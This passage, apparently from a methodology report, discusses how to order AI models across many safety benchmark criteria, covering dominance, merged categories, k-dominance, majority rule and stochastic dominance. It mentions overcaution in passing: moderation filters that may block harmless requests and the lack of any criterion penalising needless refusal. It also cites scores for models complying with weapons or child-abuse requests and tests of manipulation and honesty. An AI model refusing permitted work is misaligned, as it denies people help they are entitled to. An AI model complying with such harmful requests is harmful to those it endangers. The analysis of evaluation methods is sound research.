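GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect scores only because their providers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The counts below exclude them and cover the other 12 models. Each merged score weights every row equally.

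| Level | Criteria | Comparable pairs, all 12 models | Comparable pairs, without the safest and least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 43 | 18 of 66 | 0 of 45 |
| Groups | 16 | 24 of 66 | 3 of 45 |
| Broad areas | 4 | 40 of 66 | 19 of 45 |
| Overall average | 1 | 66 of 66 | 45 of 45 |

All 18 comparable pairs on the 43 categories include Claude Haiku 4.5, which has the highest overall score of the 12 models (0.89), or Mistral Large, which has the lowest (0.17). The other ten models range from 0.48 to 0.72 overall, but none of them dominates another.

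The table doesn't include scores for the 335 narrow risks, but no more than 18 of the 66 pairs can be comparable on all of them. This is because each category score is an average over its risks, with the same number of prompts per risk for every model.

Laws and company policies provide more lists. Zeng and colleagues match the EU's AI Act to 23 of the 45 categories, the 2023 US executive order on AI to 20, five Chinese regulations to 23, and Anthropic's usage policies to 31. A tester can score a model against any of these lists without running more prompts.

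Lists that cover different subjects can order the same two models in opposite ways. The proof for plain averages doesn't rule this out, because it requires both groupings to cover the same scores. In AIR-BENCH Live's four categories of sexual content, Llama 3 8B wins three and ties one against Grok 4.3, so it dominates Grok. Grok wins all four categories of economic harm, so it dominates Llama there. A regulator concerned only with economic harm and one concerned only with sexual content would each see a clear order, but the two orders would be opposite.

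### Who gains from the choice of criteria

If a model scores higher than every other model on some criterion, no other model can dominate it. A developer whose model is dominated can therefore change that by adding a single criterion on which the model scores highest, with no ties.

On AIR-BENCH Live's 16 groups, Claude Haiku 4.5 dominates all 11 other models in the table above. On the 43 categories, it no longer dominates Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B, in each case because of a single category. Gemini scores 0.56 to Claude's 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries, and Llama scores 0.56 to Claude's 0.50 on erotic content. Llama's overall score is only 0.53, against Claude's 0.89, but its developer could truthfully say that none of the other 11 models is at least as safe in every category.

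A developer who looks for a criterion on which its model comes first will probably find one. If a new criterion is unrelated to the old ones, each of 14 models has a 1 in 14 chance of coming first on it. A developer who tries 20 such criteria has a 77 percent chance of finding at least one on which its model comes first, and can then publish only that one.

Merging offers just as much room for choice, since nine tests can be sorted into three groups in 3,025 ways. On DeepSight, GPT-5.2 is undominated under the manipulation grouping but dominated under the honesty grouping, while the reverse is true of Gemini-3-Flash and R1. Each developer could make a reasonable case for the grouping that favors its model.

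Leaving out a criterion can also make a model look better. OpenAI removed military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 percent of requests in that category. A tester who judges OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own policy would now miss these low refusal rates. OpenAI may have had other reasons for changing the policy, but the omission still favors its newer models.

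The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show the effect of a missing criterion even more clearly. Every category in AIR-BENCH Live rewards refusal, so these two models dominate all 12 others at every level. *AIR-BENCH Live* states that it didn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests. If that were added as a criterion, the two models would no longer dominate any model that scored better on it than they did.

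### Long lists or short ones

The main argument for a long list of criteria is that people are affected by how a model behaves in their particular situation, not by its average behavior. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, refused 70 percent of requests for automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90 percent of those about insurance eligibility and social scoring, but fewer than 20 percent of those about housing and employment. Someone applying for a flat gains nothing from the model's caution about insurance, and the 70 percent figure would mislead both landlords and regulators.

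A long list of separate criteria also avoids the judgements about trade-offs that merging involves, since an average lets a point on one test make up for a point on another.

The argument for a short list is that category boundaries are partly arbitrary, and each new boundary adds a category in which a much safer model could score lower. Grok 4.3 scores 0.72 overall on AIR-BENCH Live and Mistral Large scores 0.17. Grok does better in 42 of the 43 categories, so a single category keeps it from dominating Mistral. The scores in that category suggest that it has only 24 prompts. If so, three more refusals by Grok would have produced a tie.

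That category, however, is child sexual abuse, where Grok scores 0.50, the lowest of all 14 models, and Mistral scores 0.62. The 16 groups average this category with one on other harm to children, and Grok then dominates Mistral. Merging the categories removes the technicality that made the two models incomparable, but it also hides what may be Grok's most serious failure.

Some pairs of models are incomparable because of more than one category. DeepSeek R1 scores 0.48 overall, well below Grok, but beats it in seven categories, all in content safety, including hate speech and adult content. Their incomparability across the 43 categories therefore reflects a substantive difference between the models.

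The right number of criteria depends mostly on whether strength on one can make up for weakness on another. If several criteria sample the same behaviour, such as the response to one harmful request in 20 disguises, merging them loses little and gives a more precise score. Merging is hard to justify if the criteria describe harms to different people, or if a failure on one would be serious whatever the other scores were. Correlations between scores can't settle this judgement about harm, because two criteria may rank models almost identically and still need to stay separate if the rare exception would matter a great deal.

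A fairly short list that keeps a few grave harms separate therefore seems better than either extreme. On DeepSight, the manipulation grouping is closer to this than the honesty grouping, because it keeps the test with the worst scores visible and still makes 29 pairs comparable instead of two.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to fix the criteria, groups and weights before anyone sees the scores, and to publish them with a date that outsiders can check. Few developers are as careful in their safety reports as Wang and colleagues, who wrote down their hypotheses and analysis rules before each stage of data collection. They still describe all their findings as exploratory, because no outside party had timestamped the notes and they had planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

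A fixed list of criteria eventually goes out of date, as new harms appear and old tests become too easy. Testers can number each version of the list and rescore every model on each new one. Comparing one model's score on an old version with another's on a new version would not be a fair comparison because, as with averages over different items, the models would have been tested on different things.

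Testers can also report results at several levels of detail. Merging criteria preserves dominance, so a pair that is comparable at one level stays comparable at every coarser level of the same list, and a table can show the finest level at which each pair is ordered. Claude Haiku 4.5 dominates Grok 4.3 on all 43 categories, Grok 4.3 dominates Mistral Large only once the categories are merged into 16 groups, and Llama 3.3 70B dominates Kimi K2 only once they are merged into four broad areas. These claims differ greatly in strength, but a single list would present them as equal.

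If several groupings are equally reasonable, a cautious tester can report only the pairs that are comparable under all of them. Under DeepSight's two groupings, there are 21 such pairs. GPT-4o is the safer model in eight of them, so its position doesn't depend much on the grouping. Publishing the result for every item would let others try their own groupings.

Merging scores by their minimum instead of their average avoids hiding a bad failure. In the honesty grouping, Kimi would then score 1.1 on the four remaining tests and GPT-5.2 would score 23.3, so Kimi would no longer dominate GPT-5.2. But taking the minimum compares scores from tests of very different difficulty. Manipulation is the lowest of the four scores for all 14 models, so the other three tests would not affect the merged score. Keeping manipulation as a separate criterion avoids this problem.

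It also helps if the people who choose the criteria don't have a model in the comparison. AIR-Bench partly meets this condition because it takes its categories from eight government regulations as well as 16 company policies, though the policies still give developers some influence over the list. An independent list can also be one-sided. AIR-BENCH Live, for example, has 43 criteria that reward refusal. A list therefore needs at least one criterion on which a model can score worse for being too cautious.

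## Weaker relations that order more pairs

More models become comparable if we merge criteria, or if we keep every criterion but require less for one model to rank above another. Each relation below adds a judgement about the criteria that plain dominance does not need, and the extra comparisons are only as sound as that judgement.

### Allowing a few exceptions

Suppose A *beats* B if A is at least as good on all but at most $j$ of the $k$ criteria, and better on at least one. With $j = 0$ this is ordinary dominance. Database researchers use the same relation to shorten long lists of undominated items, and call it k-dominance. Their k is the number of criteria on which the winner must be at least as good, so allowing one exception among nine criteria gives "8-dominance". Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, credit the name to a 2006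 paper by Chan and others, though Russian researchers had studied the idea earlier.

If the criteria are independent and free of ties, the number of criteria that A loses behaves like the number of tails in $k$ coin tosses. There are $\binom{k}{i}$ ways to lose exactly $i$ of them, each with probability $2^{-k}$. Adding these up for $i = 0$ to $j$ gives the chance that A beats B, and B has the same chance of beating A. As long as $j$ is less than half of $k$, both can't happen at once, so the chance that the pair is ordered is

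$$2^{1-k}\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{k}{i}$$

| Exceptions allowed | 5 criteria | 9 criteria | 13 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.39% | 0.024% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 3.9% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 100% | 18% | 2.2% |
| 3 | – | 51% | 9.2% |
| 4 | – | 100% | 27% |

Allowing four exceptions in nine criteria amounts to majority rule, which orders every pair. But allowing a fixed number of exceptions only delays the decline in ordered pairs as criteria are added. Thirteen criteria with one exception allowed leave about as few ordered pairs as nine criteria with none.

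If a model can lose one of DeepSight's nine tests and still count as beating a rival, GPT-4o beats seven rivals instead of one, by this report's count. Under the same rule, a model would beat only 0.25 of its 13 rivals on average if the tests were independent and free of ties. Two of GPT-4o's six extra wins come from excusing the near misses discussed earlier, so the rule has much the same effect as a small margin.

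The five HELM Safety tests give a similar result. Allowing one exception raises the number of ordered pairs from five of 15 to 11, and none of the six forgiven losses is larger than 4 points. Allowing two exceptions orders all 15 pairs and ranks the models in the order GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, R1 and Grok-4.

But the rule can forgive a loss of any size. Schibler and Suri (2017), in *K-Dominance in Multidimensional Data*, observe that a model is unbeaten under this rule exactly when it is undominated on every list that leaves out $j$ of the criteria. A tester who uses the rule therefore assumes that every criterion is equally expendable and that the criteria left out can change from pair to pair.

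### How exceptions lead to circles

Three invented models show the trouble this can cause.

| Model | Refusing to help with weapons (%) | Answering harmless requests (%) | Honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 99 | 88 | 80 |
| F | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| G | 60 | 92 | 84 |

If the rule lets a model win despite being worse on one criterion, E beats F, F beats G and G beats E. E beats F despite being worse at answering harmless requests, F beats G despite being worse on honesty, and G beats E despite being worse at refusing to help with weapons. In the last case, the rule ranks a model that complies with 40 percent of weapons requests above one that complies with 1 percent, because the first is 4 points better on each of the other two criteria.

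If we follow a circle from each winner to the model it beats, we return to the model we started from, so the scores on a criterion can't fall at every step. Without ties, each of the $k$ criteria therefore needs at least one step where the loser scores higher. A circle of $m$ models has $m$ steps with at most $j$ such exceptions each, so it can exist only if $mj \ge k$. With nine criteria, a circle needs at least nine models if the tester allows one exception per step, five models if the tester allows two, and three models if the tester allows three.

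A set that contains a circle may have no unbeaten model, which can't happen with ordinary dominance. Hwang and colleagues give an example with five items and five criteria in which all five items are undominated, but each loses to another once one exception is allowed.

They also prove that this is the normal outcome in very large sets. For a fixed list of independent criteria, as the set grows, the average number of unbeaten items goes to zero if there are any exceptions and to infinity if there are none. Their figures for 10,000 items show how awkward the choice can be. The last column comes from simulations.

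| Independent criteria | Undominated items | Unbeaten with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 165 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 426 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 2,603 | 227 |

With four criteria, the tester has a choice between 165 candidates and, quite often, none.

Schibler and Suri start from the loosest rule and tighten it one criterion at a time, so they don't have to fix the number of exceptions in advance. They rank items by how early they become unbeaten. In a table of 21,961 basketball seasons with 17 statistics each, 1,466 are undominated, and this method picks out a short list of the best. This makes sense for finding all-round basketball players, but applied to safety it would favor models that do well on most criteria, however badly they do on the rest.

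A better repair for safety tests is to protect one criterion, so that no model can beat another that scores higher on it. This also removes circles, except among models that tie on that criterion, because the protected score can't rise from a winner to the model it beats. If the tester protects refusals of weapons requests in the example, G no longer beats E, while E still beats F and F still beats G. The relation still isn't transitive, since E trails G on two criteria and doesn't beat it. But the tester has now stated which failure can't be offset by better scores elsewhere, and others can dispute that choice.

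### When majority comparison gives a consistent ranking

Majority rule, which ranks one model above another if it wins on more criteria than it loses, allows the most exceptions to dominance. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three models and two criteria, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest demands. A model that wins on every criterion must rank higher, the order of two models must depend only on how the criteria rank those two, and no single criterion may always decide the result. Majority rule meets all three demands when there are at least three criteria, but it can produce cycles in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

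Gordienko and colleagues, whose example of such a circle came up earlier, point out that real criteria don't produce every possible set of rankings. They look for patterns in the rankings that make circles impossible, and test three:

- Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can place the models along a line so that each criterion has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
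- Rankings are *group-separable* if we can split every subset of three or more models into two groups so that each criterion puts one group entirely above the other. Different criteria may put different groups on top.
- Rankings are *distance-restricted to degree 1* if any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of models.

With an odd number of criteria, either of the first two patterns guarantees a consistent majority ranking. The third guarantees one with three or more criteria, whether the number is odd or even.

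Single-peaked rankings can't form a circle because, of any three models on the line, the middle one never ranks last among the three. E, F and G each rank last on one criterion, so none of them can be in the middle. Group-separable rankings rule out the same circle because they require that one of any three models never ranks second among them. E, F and G each rank second once.

Rankings can fit one of these patterns even when a different model comes first on each criterion. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The rankings are single-peaked if the model with the shortest answers is placed between the other two, and that model beats each of the others on two of the three criteria.

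Gordienko and colleagues checked three benchmarks, none of which measures safety. HELM MMLU tests language models, while PMLB and OpenML are collections of data sets for testing older classification algorithms. A case is one set of models on one subject in HELM MMLU, or one data set in PMLB or OpenML.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Cases | At least one pattern holds | Consistent majority ranking | One model beats all others |
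|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | accuracy, speed, answer length | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | accuracy, training time, prediction time | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

None of the 80 OpenML data sets was single-peaked, and four were group-separable. Yet 40 gave a consistent ranking, which is possible because the patterns guarantee consistency but aren't required for it. On another 21, one algorithm beat all the others, even though some of those others formed a circle. For the remaining 19, the researchers suggest reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every algorithm outside it, which shortened the list on 18 of them. This wouldn't help with E, F and G, since the group would contain all three.

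The figures for HELM MMLU are high partly because the sets of models are small. Three random rankings give a consistent majority ranking 94 percent of the time for three models, but only 14 percent of the time for nine. With nine models and three criteria, the benchmark's real rankings still gave one 80 percent of the time.

Consistency also depended on which criteria the researchers combined. Majority rule gave a consistent ranking every time when they combined three versions of accuracy, but only in 81 percent of cases when they combined one version of accuracy with speed and answer length. Majority rule is most dependable when the criteria nearly agree, which is also when ordinary dominance leaves the fewest pairs unordered. A safety suite that tests both refusals and needless refusals is more like the combination of accuracy and speed.

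None of these patterns shows that the majority is right. G beats E by two criteria to one. With only two models there can't be a circle, so the ranking is consistent, but it still ranks the model that helps with weapons first. The tester has added the judgement that each criterion deserves one vote and that the size of a win doesn't matter.

Equal votes also make the result depend on how many similar tests a suite contains. Of the nine HELM scores discussed earlier, seven measure refusal of harmful requests, so when those seven agree, they outvote the tests of bias and needless refusal. Adding an exact copy of a criterion can change the majority result, though not dominance. Gordienko and colleagues suggest repeating a criterion's vote to give it more weight, which at least makes the weighting deliberate.

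### Using the size of differences

All the relations so far ignore how much a model wins by. Generalized stochastic dominance, which Jansen and colleagues developed for comparing classification algorithms, takes the margin into account on criteria where the size of a difference is meaningful. It uses the scores for each data set or prompt, not just averages.

The method uses value functions, which assign a single number to each combination of scores and always assign a higher number to a better combination. Under ordinary stochastic dominance, A dominates B if A's average value is at least as high as B's for *every* value function. Few pairs pass, because the condition must hold even for very strange functions, such as one that assigns nearly all its value to reaching a score of 60 and almost none to anything beyond it.

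Jansen and colleagues keep only the functions that respect the size of differences. If one improvement is at least as large as another on every criterion with a meaningful scale, it must add at least as much value. Dominance then has to hold under fewer functions, so more pairs can be ordered. To check whether A dominates B, they use linear programming to find the function least favourable to A. A dominates if it scores at least as high as B under that function. The relation is transitive, so it can't produce cycles, and it doesn't require fixed weights for the criteria.

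Suppose A scores 50 and 90 percent on two data sets, while B scores 70 and 75. If only the order of scores counts, neither dominates, because a function that mainly rewards reaching 70 ranks B higher, while one that mainly rewards reaching 90 ranks A higher. If every percentage point is worth the same, B dominates because its average is 72.5 and A's is 70.

Jansen and colleagues tried the method on eight algorithms, using 16 data sets and three measures of quality. Ordinary stochastic dominance ordered only two of the 28 pairs. Under the generalized version, gradient boosting dominated all seven other algorithms. The researchers could order still more pairs by raising a threshold, which sets the least value that any improvement may have. At the highest possible threshold, only two pairs remained incomparable.

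Generalized stochastic dominance orders more pairs than ordinary stochastic dominance, but with its threshold at zero it orders no more than ordinary dominance between average scores. If all the criteria have meaningful scales, the permitted value functions include every weighted average with positive weights, so model A can dominate model B only if A's average is at least as high on every criterion. At this threshold, the method therefore can't order two models whose averages make them incomparable, and it would add nothing to DeepSight's two comparable pairs. A higher threshold can order such models because it excludes value functions that give some criterion almost no weight, but using one requires the added judgement that no criterion is negligible.

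Even at zero, the method assumes that a difference of a given size matters equally anywhere on the scale, which is doubtful for safety. If the tester in the example counts halvings of the failure rate instead of percentage points, A averages 2.2 and B 1.9, so A dominates B, whereas B dominates A in percentage points. That change of scale would not affect ordinary dominance. A tester who doubts a scale can use only the order of its scores, but can then compare fewer pairs of models.

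The method is also hard to apply in practice because it needs a score on every criterion for each prompt or data set, and safety suites usually measure refusal, honesty and bias with separate prompts.

Text quality fits the method better, because the same passage can receive several scores. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written continuations of 50 prompts with those that a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, produced using five ways of choosing the next word. The researchers used one automatic score and ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the team, who didn't know where each text came from. They treated the size of differences in the automatic score as meaningful, but used only the order of the ratings.

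The researchers concluded, at the 5 percent significance level, that none of the five methods dominated the human text. This conclusion would still hold if one of the 50 prompts came from a very different source, but not if two did. It means only that human writing could still be the best, not that it is better than the machine's.

The study avoided fixed weights between the three scores, but one of them already included a judgement about how to trade off different qualities. The automatic score, Q\*Text, comes from *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) and combines a text's coherence, its variety and how predictable its wording is.
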